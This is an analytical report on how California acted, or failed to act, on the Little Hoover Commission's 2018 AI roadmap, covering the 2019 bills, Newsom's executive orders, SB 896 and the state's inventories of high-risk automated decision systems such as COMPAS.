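# What became of the Little Hoover Commission's 2018 AI roadmap for California

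## What the 2018 roadmap asked California to do

On November 27, 2018, California's Little Hoover Commission, an independent agency that advises the Governor and Legislature, published its proposals for how the state should handle artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), described in its subtitle as a roadmap, made ten recommendations. Most aimed to prepare state government and workers to use AI, and none would have restricted it. California has since debated an AI commission, ordered its agencies to study generative AI (software that produces text, images and similar content) and passed laws on the most capable AI systems. Even where the Commission anticipated these steps, its roadmap did not necessarily cause them.

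### An agency that can only advise

The Commission dates from 1962 and studies how the executive branch works. It has thirteen members, nine of them from the public. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 8501*, the Governor appoints five of the public members and legislative leaders appoint four, with no more than five of the nine from one party. The other four members are two senators, who must be from different parties, and two Assembly members, who must also be from different parties.

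The Commission has considerable powers to investigate. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 8541*, it can subpoena witnesses and papers, take testimony under oath, obtain the records of any state department and ask a court to deal with people who refuse. The law in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* also allows it to make recommendations to the Governor and Legislature whenever it thinks necessary, but does not require either to follow them. The California Regulatory Law Reporter's *Commission on California State Government Organization and Economy* (1992) called the Commission "a purely advisory entity". A recommendation therefore has no effect until a legislator introduces it as a bill, or a governor or agency acts on it. The Commission does support such bills once they exist.

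The Little Hoover Commission held one formal hearing for its AI study, on January 25, 2018. The hearing was titled "Artificial Intelligence: Applications and Implications", according to a background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The witnesses listed in GovTech's *Artificial intelligence on agenda for oversight panel* included the consulting firm McKinsey and two University of Southern California researchers who used AI in teaching homeless young people about HIV.

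Two witnesses wanted quite different things from the state. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought California should first build up its own expertise so that officials would not have to take other people's word for what the technology could do. Calo (2018), in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, also urged the state to use its purchasing power to demand good practice from vendors. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, thought a "techno-panic" was under way. Atkinson (2018), in *Testimony of Robert D. Atkinson*, told California to adopt AI widely in government, help workers change jobs and impose no AI regulations of its own.

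Two advisory meetings followed, in May and August. Unions and labor statisticians dominated the May meeting. An official from the state's human resources department said at the meeting that departments' strategic plans did not yet include AI, mostly for lack of information, according to GovTech's *At Hoover Hearing, Data and Labor Emerge as Keys to AI Growth*.

In July the Commission surveyed 84 state agencies, and 25 replied. Of those, 80 percent reported no current use of AI, while "nearly 23 percent" meant to use it within a decade. (No whole number out of 25 gives 23 percent, but 5 out of 22 does, so a few agencies probably skipped that question.) The 59 missing replies are a bigger problem. The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Board of Parole Hearings did not respond, yet the Commission knew that both used COMPAS, a program that scores a person's risk of reoffending.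 Some of the uses that agencies did report were very modest, such as software that put due dates on a calendar. The survey is fair evidence that few agencies thought of themselves as AI users, but poor evidence of how many used AI.

### The ten recommendations

The Commission argued for action mostly on the grounds of competition. It cited an estimate that AI would add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, put California's share at well over $400 billion, and listed governments that had started sooner, from France and China to Indiana and Vermont. It wanted the incoming Governor and Legislature to begin work on an AI agenda in early 2019.

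| Group | No. | What the Commission asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and planning | 1 | An AI special advisor in the Governor's cabinet, who writes a strategic plan and reports every year |
| | 2 | A chief AI officer in every state agency or standalone department |
| | 3 | Encouragement for independent offices, such as the Controller and the university boards, to name such officers too |
| | 4 | A strategic plan from every agency that covers its use of AI and ways to limit the effect on jobs |
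| Education and training | 5 | One statewide plan to prepare future workers, covering schools, universities and training providers |
| | 10 | Apprenticeships and training for public and private employees whose jobs AI may displace or change |
| Data on jobs | 6 | Better data on jobs and skills, shared across government with privacy protections |
| | 9 | Better data on at-risk jobs, possibly through a new state survey about automation |
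| AI commission | 7 | A body of outside experts to develop AI demonstration projects for critical state services |
| Investment | 8 | Sustained efforts to stimulate AI investment and research within an ethical framework |

Under recommendations 1 to 4, the chief AI officers would report to their agency secretaries and coordinate with the Governor's advisor, who would also oversee the "safe, beneficial and transparent deployment" of AI in state government. This oversight role is about the closest the ten recommendations come to a safety duty, and it covers only the state's own systems.

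The Commission had found gaps in AI education. A search of the community colleges' website for "artificial intelligence" returned nothing. The state had just adopted its first computer science standards for schools, which included AI for grades 9 to 12 but no ethics. Recommendation 5 would have made ethics a core competency for anyone seeking AI training. It called for consulting unions as well as employers, with apprenticeships as the near-term goal. In support, the Commission noted that the Legislature had already endorsed the Asilomar principles, guidelines from AI researchers that call for sharing AI's benefits broadly.

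California's Employment Development Department forecasts jobs with software and assumptions from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. The federal model projects past trends forward and assumes that labor supply and demand stay in balance, so it can miss a sudden shift caused by new technology. The surveys that feed the forecasts also had no questions about jobs lost or changed through automation, and many technology companies did not fill them in. In Recommendation 9, the Commission suggested an extra state survey with the missing questions. It did not propose making replies compulsory, so companies that ignored the existing voluntary surveys could ignore the new one too.

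Recommendation 7 called for an AI commission, similar to one Calo had proposed but with a different purpose. Calo wanted a standalone commission whose expertise legislators, courts and agencies could draw on, for instance when a court had to decide whether to buy an AI system. The roadmap's commission would develop demonstration projects and bring the successful ones into state services, so its role was more to spread AI through government than to judge it.

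Recommendation 8 is the vaguest of the ten. It doesn't specify how much to spend, although the Commission noted elsewhere that France planned to spend €1.5 billion over five years. The other nine recommendations also have no budget or deadline.

Outside the numbered list, the Commission called for public engagement, reasoning that press coverage of AI was heavy but basic understanding remained low. It envisioned officials both informing and listening to the public through legislative and agency hearings, online presentations, and surveys like those used by Denmark, France and the United Kingdom, with equal weight on listening.

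### Five ways to regulate, none of them chosen

The Commission accepted that algorithms can make biased or mistaken decisions, and it laid out five responses that California "could consider":

1. Industry standards for disclosing and explaining algorithms, including their data sources and assumptions.
2. Disclosure or explanation required by law, in varying detail.
3. Rules for what the state itself buys, including open-source requirements for some contracts.
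4. Rules for particular sectors, above all sensitive ones such as criminal justice and health.
5. Government approval of some or all AI products before they reach the market.

The first of these leaves companies in charge of their own disclosures, while the last would treat AI products somewhat as the federal government treats new drugs. The Commission did not rank them. It worried that a single state can be "both a leader and a potential roadblock", and that heavy regulation could keep people from using AI even where it improved results and cut costs. For the short term, it advised learning about AI's promise and pitfalls "long before taking permanent and disruptive action."

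The Commission's position fell between those of the two witnesses. Calo had also wanted learning to come first, but expected AI to need new or adjusted laws eventually. Atkinson wanted no state rules on AI at all. The Commission kept every option open, so nearly any later AI law in California, and nearly any veto of one, is consistent with some sentence in the roadmap. The bias it discussed was a problem of existing systems. It thought general AI, meaning smarter-than-human systems that work across many areas, was probably several decades away or more.

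### One million to eleven million jobs

The roadmap estimated that AI could affect "from 1 million to 11 million California jobs", based on 18,783,600 people employed in the state. The main text gives job losses of 5 percent and job changes of up to 60 percent, but the endnote explaining the estimate cites 5 percent and 47 percent. The upper estimate of 11 million matches 60 percent, since 47 percent would be about 8.8 million jobs.

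| Share | What the share measures | Share of 18,783,600 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Upper limit on jobs that McKinsey expected automation to take over completely | 939,180 |
| 47% | US employment at risk of automation, in a 2013 Oxford study | 8,828,292 |
| 60% | Jobs that AI could change, in the roadmap's main text | 11,270,160 |

Only 60 percent gives 11 million. The endnote's own percentages would have produced a range of about 0.9 to 8.8 million.

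Later in the roadmap, the Commission describes the McKinsey finding behind the 60 percent figure more exactly: in 60 percent of *occupations*, at least a third of the work activities could be automated. Occupations vary enormously in size, so the share of jobs could be well above or below 60 percent. The range also combines two different measures, since the low end counts jobs that disappear and the high end counts jobs in which some of the tasks change.

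At the January hearing, Atkinson had already called the 47 percent estimate "vastly exaggerated", partly because the Oxford researchers had counted occupations such as fashion modeling as automatable. He estimated that at most about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk by 2024, which would be roughly 1.5 million in California. He also argued that losing 47 percent of jobs over 20 years would correspond to productivity growth of 3.1 percent a year, slower than in the 1960s, when unemployment was very low. This is a decent reply to fears of mass unemployment, but it doesn't address which workers would be harmed. Annette Bernhardt, a labor researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Commission that women, immigrants and workers of color depend heavily on the routine jobs most at risk. She also expected gradual changes in tasks and skills to affect more workers than large-scale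 automation would. If she is right, the high end of the range is more interesting, as long as it isn't read as a forecast of layoffs.

### First readers

The day after publication, the news site YubaNet (2018) carried a statement by the Commission's chair, Pedro Nava, that repeated the number without its caveats. He said that "anywhere from 1 to 11 million California jobs" could be affected and that California "isn't truly engaged in the race".

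The trade press concentrated on state government's lack of preparation. GovTech's *Watchdog Report* summarized the recommendations fairly well, but then said the Commission "also recommends" the five regulatory options for the public sector. This was a significant mistake, because the Commission had presented them only as options, and they included requiring approval before sale. Only the purchasing rules were specifically about the public sector.

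Employment lawyers read the roadmap as a document about training. Lotito and Scherer, in *A Roadmap for the Future of Work*, written for the law firm Littler around the start of 2019, concentrated on recommendations 5, 6, 9 and 10. They found the Commission's views on the labor market "in full accord" with those of the Emma Coalition, an employers' group that Littler had helped to launch, so their welcome was not impartial. They also asked who would pay for the retraining, which the Commission had left open.

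### Shaping and anticipating

Many of the roadmap's ideas were already circulating by late 2018. Calo had proposed an expert commission months earlier, and Vermont had already set up an AI task force. When California later did something similar, it may have been acting on the roadmap or on the same ideas from other sources.

In this report, the roadmap *shaped* a later step if a document or a participant traces that step to it, such as a bill analysis that cites the roadmap or a legislator who credits the Commission. It only *anticipated* a step that resembles a recommendation but has no such trace. Close wording is only a reason to look for a link. For example, the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976* (2019) would have created an advisory AI commission to plan "demonstration projects" for state services, which is nearly the language of Recommendation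 7. Even so, the roadmap shaped that bill only if someone involved named it as a source.

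## The 2019 bills and the Future of Work Commission

AB 976 came from the roadmap. Ed Chau, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, introduced the bill in February 2019 with two Republicans, Kevin Kiley and Jay Obernolte. The committee's staff wrote that it "arises out of the [Little Hoover Commission] Report's recommendations". Three other bills that year touched on the roadmap's proposals, and none of the four took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom meanwhile set up a Future of Work Commission, which covered some of the same topics but has a much weaker connection to the roadmap.

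### AB 976 and the AI commission

Recommendation 7 and AB 976 both called for experts from private industry, government, nonprofits, unions and academia. Under the recommendation, these experts would work on demonstration projects and advance the government's use of data science. Committee staff thought the bill had "fully adopted" the work on projects and incorporated the data science. That slightly overstates what the bill did, because its eight members would only have proposed a plan for soliciting projects, and the state would have needed another law to carry it out. Chau said that choosing projects took more expertise than the Commission's study had allowed.

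The roadmap supplied the purpose of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 976* (2019), but probably not its design. Some of the bill's findings are nearly the Little Hoover Commission's own sentences, including one that California "has the opportunity to marshal" public and private resources to address AI. But the structure of the new body matches an earlier proposal. In June 2018, five months before the roadmap, Senator Henry Stern had proposed an eight-member Commission on the Future of Work in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1470* (2018). Both bills gave the Governor four appointments, including one for organized labor and one for the private sector, gave legislative leaders two, and filled the last two seats with state officials. Under both, "the parties meeting and conferring" need not implement the findings, which is an odd phrase because neither bill mentions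 such parties. The drafters may have used the same template twice.

The Little Hoover Commission and the Future of Life Institute registered support, and no organization registered opposition. The institute, a nonprofit, had hosted the conference that produced the Asilomar principles. It liked the inclusion of outside experts and thought carefully monitored pilot projects would let the state deal with unexpected harms before using AI more widely.

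Nobody voted against AB 976 at any stage. According to LegiScan's *CA AB976*, it passed the Assembly 78 to 0 in May and a Senate policy committee 16 to 0 in June. Amendments on July 1 would have required the new body to gather public input every year and report annually from November 2021 until the law expired at the start of 2025. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that it later decides on together. On August 30 the committee held the bill under submission, meaning it kept the bill without voting to advance it, which usually ends a bill.

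LegiScan's history gives no reason. Committees usually use a suspense file to review bills for cost, and the July amendments had turned a single report into years of work. But the members would have been paid only travel expenses, so the cost was probably small.

### Standards, plans and advisers

Kiley's AB 459 would also have had the new AI commission recommend minimum standards for the state's own use of AI. The standards would have covered human responsibility, appeals, record-keeping, explainability, security, privacy, bias and job losses, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459* (2019). An early version called for a way to appeal decisions "to use" AI tools, and Kiley agreed to change this to decisions "made by" them. Staff treated the original wording as a drafting error, but it would have let people contest whether an agency should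 use AI at all.

Staff wrote that AB 459 "appears to take into consideration" the roadmap's discussion of privacy and accountability. In his own statement, Kiley instead credited a 2018 resolution he had written, in which the Legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for nearly the same list of standards when it supported AB 976. None of the roadmap's ten recommendations calls for minimum standards, so the roadmap probably shaped AB 459 mainly by supplying the commission the bill relied on. AB 459 could take effect only if AB 976 did, so it had no prospect of doing so after August 30.

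Senator Ling Ling Chang, a Republican, took up Recommendations 1, 3 and 4 in SB 348. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 348* (2019) encouraged the Controller, the Treasurer, the Secretary of State, the California State University and the University of California to name chief AI officers. Recommendation 3 lists the same five offices in the same order. *State Lawmakers Take Aim at AI, Proposing Commission, Planning, Guidelines*, an article from Techwire, a news site covering government technology in California, also described the bill as "building on recent findings" by the Commission. The matching list and the press report make it reasonable to conclude that the roadmap shaped SB 348.

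SB 348 was weak from the start. It encouraged the Governor to appoint an AI adviser but did not require it. Its one binding duty was strategic planning, which the first version required of the secretaries of certain state agencies. By May, only the Department of Technology and the Department of Motor Vehicles had to write a plan, and the June version required one only from the Department of Technology. Recommendation 4 had called for a plan from every agency. The bill passed the Senate 38 to 0, but two members of an Assembly committee voted against it in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB348*. Chang canceled its Assembly Appropriations hearing on August 14, and it went no further.

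Kiley's legislative director had told Techwire that the three bills could "nest nicely within one another". Chang's bill included separate wording for whether AB 976 passed or failed, but Kiley's bill had no such fallback.

Ian Calderon's AB 1576 dealt with private companies instead. As it stood in April, the bill would have set up a working group under the Government Operations Agency to study how California businesses used AI and the risks this created, including to privacy. The roadmap discussed such risks but did not recommend a study of this kind, and the committee's summaries do not connect the bill to the Commission.

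### AB 594 and the optional AI officer

AB 594, by Assembly member Rudy Salas, went further than the others. Salas introduced it in February 2019 as only a statement of intent to legislate on AI. By March 19 he had turned it into the California Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020, with a mandatory chief AI officer and an advisory commission of its own. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 594* (2019), staff warned legislators against creating duplicate commissions. The table compares three versions of the bill, using the text and amendments in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019).

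| Provision | March 19 | May 16 | August 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI officer in the Department of Technology | Required | Required | Optional post, with no title |
| Officer's advice on retraining workers | Required | Required | Removed |
| Separate AI commission | Eight members | Removed | None |
| Guidelines for the state's use of AI | None | None | Required by January 1, 2021 |

Although the bill shrank, the August amendments added a duty to adopt guidelines covering ethical use, ways to find efficient projects, new technologies and benefits to workers. The department also had to consider the recommendations of Newsom's Future of Work Commission, which came out in March 2021, two months after the guidelines were due.

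Salas relied on the roadmap's survey to argue for AB 594. He stated that "Most California [s]tate [a]gencies, 80 percent, do not currently use AI", but the figure described only the minority of agencies that had replied. Staff also cited the roadmap and thought the bill could help with the lack of leadership that the Commission had found. The Commission had wanted an adviser in the Governor's cabinet and an officer in every agency, but Salas proposed one officer inside the Department of Technology.

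AB 594 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and received final approval in the Assembly 79 to 0, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Newsom vetoed it on October 2. In *AB 594 Veto Message*, Newsom (2019) wrote that legislation was "not necessary" because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating technologies such as AI and the Future of Work Commission was examining AI's effects on work.

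He was right about the optional post, which the department's director hardly needed a law to create. The guidelines are harder to dismiss, because the department had the authority to write them but no deadline, and the Future of Work Commission's subject was jobs, not how agencies should use AI.

### The Future of Work Commission

Newsom created the Future of Work Commission by executive order on May 1, 2019 (Office of the Governor of California, *On International Workers’ Day, Governor Newsom Celebrates Dignity of Work*, 2019). In August he replaced that order with *Executive Order N-17-19* (Office of the Governor of California, 2019), which directed the commission to study the jobs Californians could have in coming decades, the impact of technology on work, and ways to improve wages, working conditions and the safety net. The new order does not mention the roadmap or the Little Hoover Commission.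 It focuses on the gap between rich and poor, whereas the roadmap stressed a race that California might lose.

*Governor Gavin Newsom Announces Members of the Future of Work Commission* (Office of the Governor of California, 2019) lists the 21 members. The co-chairs were Mary Kay Henry, who led the Service Employees International Union, and James Manyika, who headed McKinsey's research arm. Other members included union officials, the chief executives of the freelancing platform Upwork and the hospital system CommonSpirit Health, the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, the state Controller, and Stern, who had proposed a similar body in 2018. The James Irvine Foundation and the Ford Foundation paid for support from the Institute for the Future, a research group.

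Newsom announced these names on August 30, the same day Senate Appropriations held AB 976. Legislators may have seen less need for an AI commission once the Governor had a commission on a related subject, but this is only a guess, and the two bodies would have done different work.

AI soon became a minor theme. In a September 2019 briefing for its members, the California Future of Work Commission (2019) set the goal of "a new social compact for California workers" and a scope well beyond automation. The news site Capital & Main reported that members had talked about AI, but even more about the gig economy. The pandemic then raised California's unemployment rate from 3.9 percent in February 2020 to 16.4 percent in April.

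The final report, the California Future of Work Commission's *A New Social Compact for Work and Workers* (2021), has fifteen findings, most of them about pay, job quality and security. It found that 31 percent of California workers earned less than $15 an hour, that fewer than half reported having a quality job, and that union membership had fallen from 24 percent of workers in 1980 to 15 percent in 2018. Only one finding is mainly about workplace technology. The report called for transparency when employers collect workers' data, and for action against algorithmic bias in hiring and worker assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *A 'new social compact'* (2021) led with poverty, low wages and the safety net.

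The report made five recommendations, each with a target for 2030:

1. Enough jobs for everyone who wants to work, with government as a backstop.
2. An end to working poverty in the most vulnerable occupations, especially in hospitality, retail and care.
3. Twice the share of workers with access to benefits.
4. At least 1.5 new high-quality jobs for every new low-quality one.
5. Two to three times the share of workers in "future jobs", and two to three times as many workers with the skills for them.

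Three of the roadmap's recommendations overlap with this work:

| Roadmap | 2019 executive order | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| No. 5: one statewide plan to prepare future workers | Proposals for the nation's largest adult learning program | Incentives for employers to train workers in skills for future jobs |
| No. 9: better data on jobs at risk from AI | A study of which technologies could affect particular industries and occupations | An index of job quality, based at first on federal wage data |
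| No. 10: apprenticeships and training for workers affected by AI | Proposals for training and apprenticeships | Apprenticeships in more occupations, aimed at low-income and unemployed people |

The two reports are most alike on apprenticeships, but the Little Hoover Commission was thinking of workers whose jobs AI would change or remove, while the 2021 report focused mostly on people who were already poor or out of work. They have little in common on data. A job quality index could show that warehouse wages were falling but not whether software was the cause, which the extra survey in Recommendation 9 was meant to find out.

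The roadmap anticipated parts of the Future of Work Commission's agenda, but there is no good evidence that it shaped them. In their letter, the commission's co-chairs thank "other task forces on the future of work" without naming any, and the executive summary does not mention the roadmap.

### Stern's bill and the people in common

Stern's SB 1470 is a more likely origin for Newsom's Future of Work Commission. It had almost the same name and a similar mission, and it came first. The Little Hoover Commission described the bill in its roadmap, so it knew of the idea before publishing its own. Similar wording is another small clue. Stern's bill credited technology with "leaps in science and the arts", Newsom's order credited it with "leaps in science, art, and education", and both mention high-quality goods and services nearby. The order does not credit Stern, but he got a seat on the commission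 it created.

SB 1470 had less support than its record suggests. LegiScan's *CA SB1470* lists a 39 to 0 Senate vote on May 31, 2018, but the bill then concerned a program to help at-risk young people finish school. Stern replaced its contents with the future-of-work proposal on June 18. One Assembly committee approved that version 7 to 0, and Assembly Appropriations held it on August 16. Stern tried again in February 2019 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 730* (2019), which was nearly identical. That bill later took the title "Commission on Tech Equity", perhaps because Newsom had already used the original name. It also stopped in committee, on August 30.

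The roadmap could also have reached Newsom's administration through people. Its list of ten top experts included Lenny Mendonca, a former McKinsey partner who co-chaired the reform group California Forward. By August 2019 Mendonca was Newsom's Chief Economic and Business Advisor, and the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Future of Work Commission* names him as one of three officials the Governor asked to help lead the new body. By the following April, the California Future of Work Commission's *Update on Progress* (2020) called him the "former" adviser. Fei-Fei Li was on the same list of experts, and the roadmap's reading list included a paper by Thomas Kalil, another of Newsom's appointees.

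These overlaps show that the Commission knew of Mendonca, Li and Kalil, but not that any of the three used the roadmap. All were prominent enough for Newsom to find them without it. Mendonca's job also differed from the one proposed in Recommendation 1, a cabinet adviser on AI.

### The Commission asks again

The Commission later returned to the subject in a post titled "How California Can Better Harness the Power of Artificial Intelligence". Techwire's *Oversight Group Offers Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* dates the post January 25 but gives no year. The post mentions an event in fall 2020, so it dates from 2021 at the earliest, and probably from that year.

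That event was the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice, a group run by the Department of Technology to spread knowledge of AI and related projects. The Commission cited it as evidence that the state had "made progress". None of the roadmap's ten recommendations was to create such a group, although its aims included having officials learn about AI and coordinate their work. Here again, the roadmap at most anticipated what the state did.

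The group was still meeting in June 2025, when more than 200 state employees from 67 departments and agencies attended, according to the California Department of Technology's *Shaping AI in State Government* (2025). It was at first open to "anyone interested", but by 2026 the department's *AI Community Meetings* described it as an internal group for state employees. The 2025 attendance suggests far more interest than the Commission found in 2018, but it is weak evidence of how agencies use AI.

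The post repeated four requests from the roadmap: an AI adviser in the cabinet, strategic plans from every agency, an AI commission, and better data on jobs at risk. The 2019 bills had proposed the first three in some form. The Commission's executive director, Ethan Rarick, told Techwire that "most of our recommendations remain important issues" and that the Commission had deliberately left the details of the strategic plan flexible. He also said that how the jobs data was eventually used would probably depend on what the analysis found.

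Techwire also asked the Department of Technology for its view. Pam Haase, a deputy director, replied that the department was evaluating AI under its existing authority and working with several departments on its ethical use. Newsom had said much the same when he vetoed AB 594.

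## The 2023 executive order and AI in state agencies

On September 6, 2023, Newsom issued Executive Order N-12-23, which directed state agencies to study generative AI, write guidelines for it and test it. He did this without a new law, in keeping with the reason he had given for vetoing AB 594. The order called for guidelines like the ones in that bill, but it came three years later and covered only generative AI.

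In the State of California's *Executive order* (2023), Newsom described the technology as advancing "at an exponential pace" and listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination among the possible dangers. The Little Hoover Commission had worried mostly about bias, privacy and jobs.

### Deadlines and results

The table shows the order's main duties by deadline. The last column comes from the State of California's *Reports*, an official list of documents on the state's generative AI work. A dash means only that the list has no matching report, and some of the work would not have produced one.

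| Due | Duty | Who had to do it | Report dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2023 | Draft a report on benefits and risks | Government Operations Agency, Department of Technology, Office of Data and Innovation, Governor's business office | November 2023 |
| November 5, 2023 | Appoint a senior manager to inventory high-risk uses of generative AI | Every agency under the Governor | – |
| January 2024 | Issue guidelines for purchasing, use and training | Government Operations, General Services, Technology, state cybersecurity center | – |
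| March 2024 | Analyze threats to energy infrastructure, then brief the Governor in secret | State cybersecurity and threat assessment centers | – |
| March 2024 | Set up "sandboxes", approved environments for testing AI tools | Technology | – |
| July 2024 | Write guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities | Government Operations, Technology, Data and Innovation | December 2024 |
| July 2024 | Consider pilot projects | Every agency under the Governor | – |
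| July 2024 | Offer training to state employees | Government Operations, Technology, Human Resources, labor agency | July 2024 |
| During 2024 | Hold a summit with UC Berkeley and Stanford | Governor's business office, Government Operations | – |
| January 1, 2025 | Set criteria for judging effects on state workers | Government Operations, Human Resources, labor agency | July 2025 |
| January 2025 | Update project approval, purchasing and contract terms | Government Operations, General Services, Technology | February 2025 |

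Other duties had no deadline. Agencies had to consider where buying generative AI would improve their work, and their lawyers had to watch for its effects on the regulations the agencies administered. Newsom used the word "consider" for the pilots too, so an agency could comply by thinking about a pilot and deciding against it.

The benefits and risks report came out a little over two weeks after the drafting deadline. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the 34-page report suggested using generative AI to translate government materials, look for fraud in tax claims, summarize public comments and answer questions about services. Its concerns included privacy, misinformation and bias. The roadmap had given more adventurous examples, such as predicting forest fires and finding invasive species. Most of the 2023 uses were office tasks, which language models were good at and which make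 up much of state government's work.

The guidelines on vulnerable communities, which were supposed to influence whether an agency used a tool at all, were five months late. The delay may not have mattered much, because the pilots were also slow. The California Government Operations Agency's *Accomplishments 2024* (2025) lists sandboxes and proofs of concept among the year's work. But the State of California's *California advances GenAI projects to streamline state work* (2024) shows that in mid-December 2024 the state was still inviting companies to submit formal proposals for three projects, on housing, the budget and jobs.

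The workforce criteria, which departments were to use to evaluate their own generative AI projects, were six months late. The California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) presents them as building on the 2023 report, the purchasing guidelines and the July 2024 workforce report, with an emphasis on communication, staff skills and managing change.

### What SB 896 made permanent

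Senator Bill Dodd's Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), put part of the executive order into statute, so a later governor cannot undo that part by withdrawing the order. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2024.

The law kept several of the order's duties but made them less urgent. *Government Code § 11549.65* requires the Department of Technology to update the benefits and risks report "as needed". It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats to critical infrastructure "as appropriate", whereas the order had set a date for the energy analysis. Newsom had included civil society among the groups to consult on the report, but the law mentions only academia, industry experts and employee organizations. The same section repeats the instructions to consider buying generative AI and to have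 lawyers review its effect on regulations.

### The order and the roadmap

Newsom did not mention the roadmap or the Little Hoover Commission anywhere in the order. When he told agencies what their guidelines should build on, he chose two federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The roadmap therefore anticipated parts of the order, but the order offers no evidence that it shaped them.

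The biggest omission is Recommendation 1, the AI adviser in the cabinet. The California Government Operations Agency leads the work instead, according to its *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*. This gave the state a coordinator, but nobody had to write the statewide strategic plan or the annual reports to the Governor that the Commission wanted.

The senior manager in each agency only slightly resembles the chief AI officer of Recommendation 2, because the order told the manager to maintain an inventory, whereas the Commission wanted the officer to develop and carry out the agency's AI strategy. The order did not require agencies to have such a strategy, so Recommendation 4 also went unmet.

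Recommendation 5 called for one plan to prepare California's future workers, from schools to training providers. The order's training was for existing state employees, which is closer to Recommendation 10. The order did match the Commission's advice to listen to workers and unions. Seven provisions directed agencies to consult state employees or the organizations that represent them.

The order most closely matches Recommendation 7, which called for an AI commission to develop demonstration projects. That commission was never created. Newsom instead ordered agencies to consider pilot projects themselves and to measure whether the projects helped residents and staff. By December 2025, he was also promoting a Governor's Innovation Council (Governor of California, 2025). Judging by its name, the council may be a body of outside advisers, which would not necessarily build and test projects as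 Recommendation 7 proposed.

The order also took up rules for what the state buys, one of the roadmap's five regulatory options. Calo had argued for such rules too, and the idea was fairly common by 2023.

### COMPAS and the two inventories

The risk-scoring program COMPAS is a good test of whether the state now knows what AI it uses, because the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Board of Parole Hearings were already using it in 2018. The roadmap described a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that in Florida COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as future offenders as it was white defendants. ProPublica had not studied its use in California.

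The inventory in Newsom's order covered only generative AI, so it would have missed COMPAS. A broader law, AB 302, followed on October 13, 2023. It requires the Department of Technology to report every year on high-risk automated decision systems, meaning software that assists or replaces human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. AB 302 had an origin separate from the roadmap. Civil rights, privacy and civil liberties groups pushed for the law, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), first published by the news site CalMatters.

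The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), found no high-risk systems. Low response was a problem in the Commission's 2018 survey, but 198 of 204 agencies replied to this inventory, including Corrections and the Board of Parole Hearings.

In June 2026 the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) reported six systems in use, including COMPAS:

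| Agency | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | COMPAS | Planning rehabilitation |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicting felony arrests within three years of release to parole |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommending penalties for parole violations, and whether to end parole |
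| California State University | Proctorio | Running exams remotely |
| California State University | Turnitin's AI writing detector | Detecting AI-written assignments |
| Employment Development Department | Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect | Finding fraud in unemployment claims |

The corrections department changed its answer between the two inventories, although the legal definition stayed the same. The department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, LAist reported. The definition covers systems that merely assist a decision, so COMPAS counted even though staff can override its scores.

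The Department of Technology attributed the higher total to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. This is at best a partial explanation. The department said it interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems. It could use those interviews to confirm or remove reported systems, and six agencies withdrew everything they had reported, but it could not use them to find systems at agencies that had reported none. Corrections must have decided to report COMPAS before anyone interviewed it about the program. Press attention may have helped, since CalMatters had questioned the first inventory and pointed to software at Corrections and the Employment Development Department.

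The underlying weakness is that each agency still decides whether its own systems count. The Board of Parole Hearings, for example, used COMPAS in 2018 but is not among the four agencies that reported systems in 2026. It may have stopped using the program, left the reporting to Corrections, or answered wrongly, and its absence from the list doesn't show which.

Corrections now describes COMPAS mainly as a way to identify needs. Staff conduct a 74-question interview, and the program scores the person in areas such as substance abuse and employment. A high score can lead to a referral to treatment. The department's main tool for predicting reoffending is the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, gender and criminal history. The two tools' roles overlap somewhat, since Corrections also credits COMPAS with identifying "High Risk" people for closer parole supervision.

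Anyone whom the other tool scores at 5, the highest level, cannot join the state's community reentry programs and faces stricter supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a person who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

When the California Department of Technology asked agencies about audits for bias, the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation responded that, for COMPAS, staff can override the tool and receive training. It said elsewhere that it periodically commissions independent validation studies, but it gave no results by race. Eight years after the roadmap, the public can confirm that California uses COMPAS but still cannot tell from the inventory whether the racial disparity reported in Florida also exists in California.

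LAist also reported that the inventory leaves out the courts and the University of California, which the law exempts, as well as the state's generative AI pilots, a California State University contract for ChatGPT, and Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a tool that drafts documents does not necessarily help decide anyone's benefits. The omission of tax systems is harder to defend. The Department of Technology considers them outside the law's six categories, which include housing, education and criminal justice. But the law introduces those categories with the word "including", and the inventory lists an unfinished system for checking cannabis packaging, which does not fit any of them well either.

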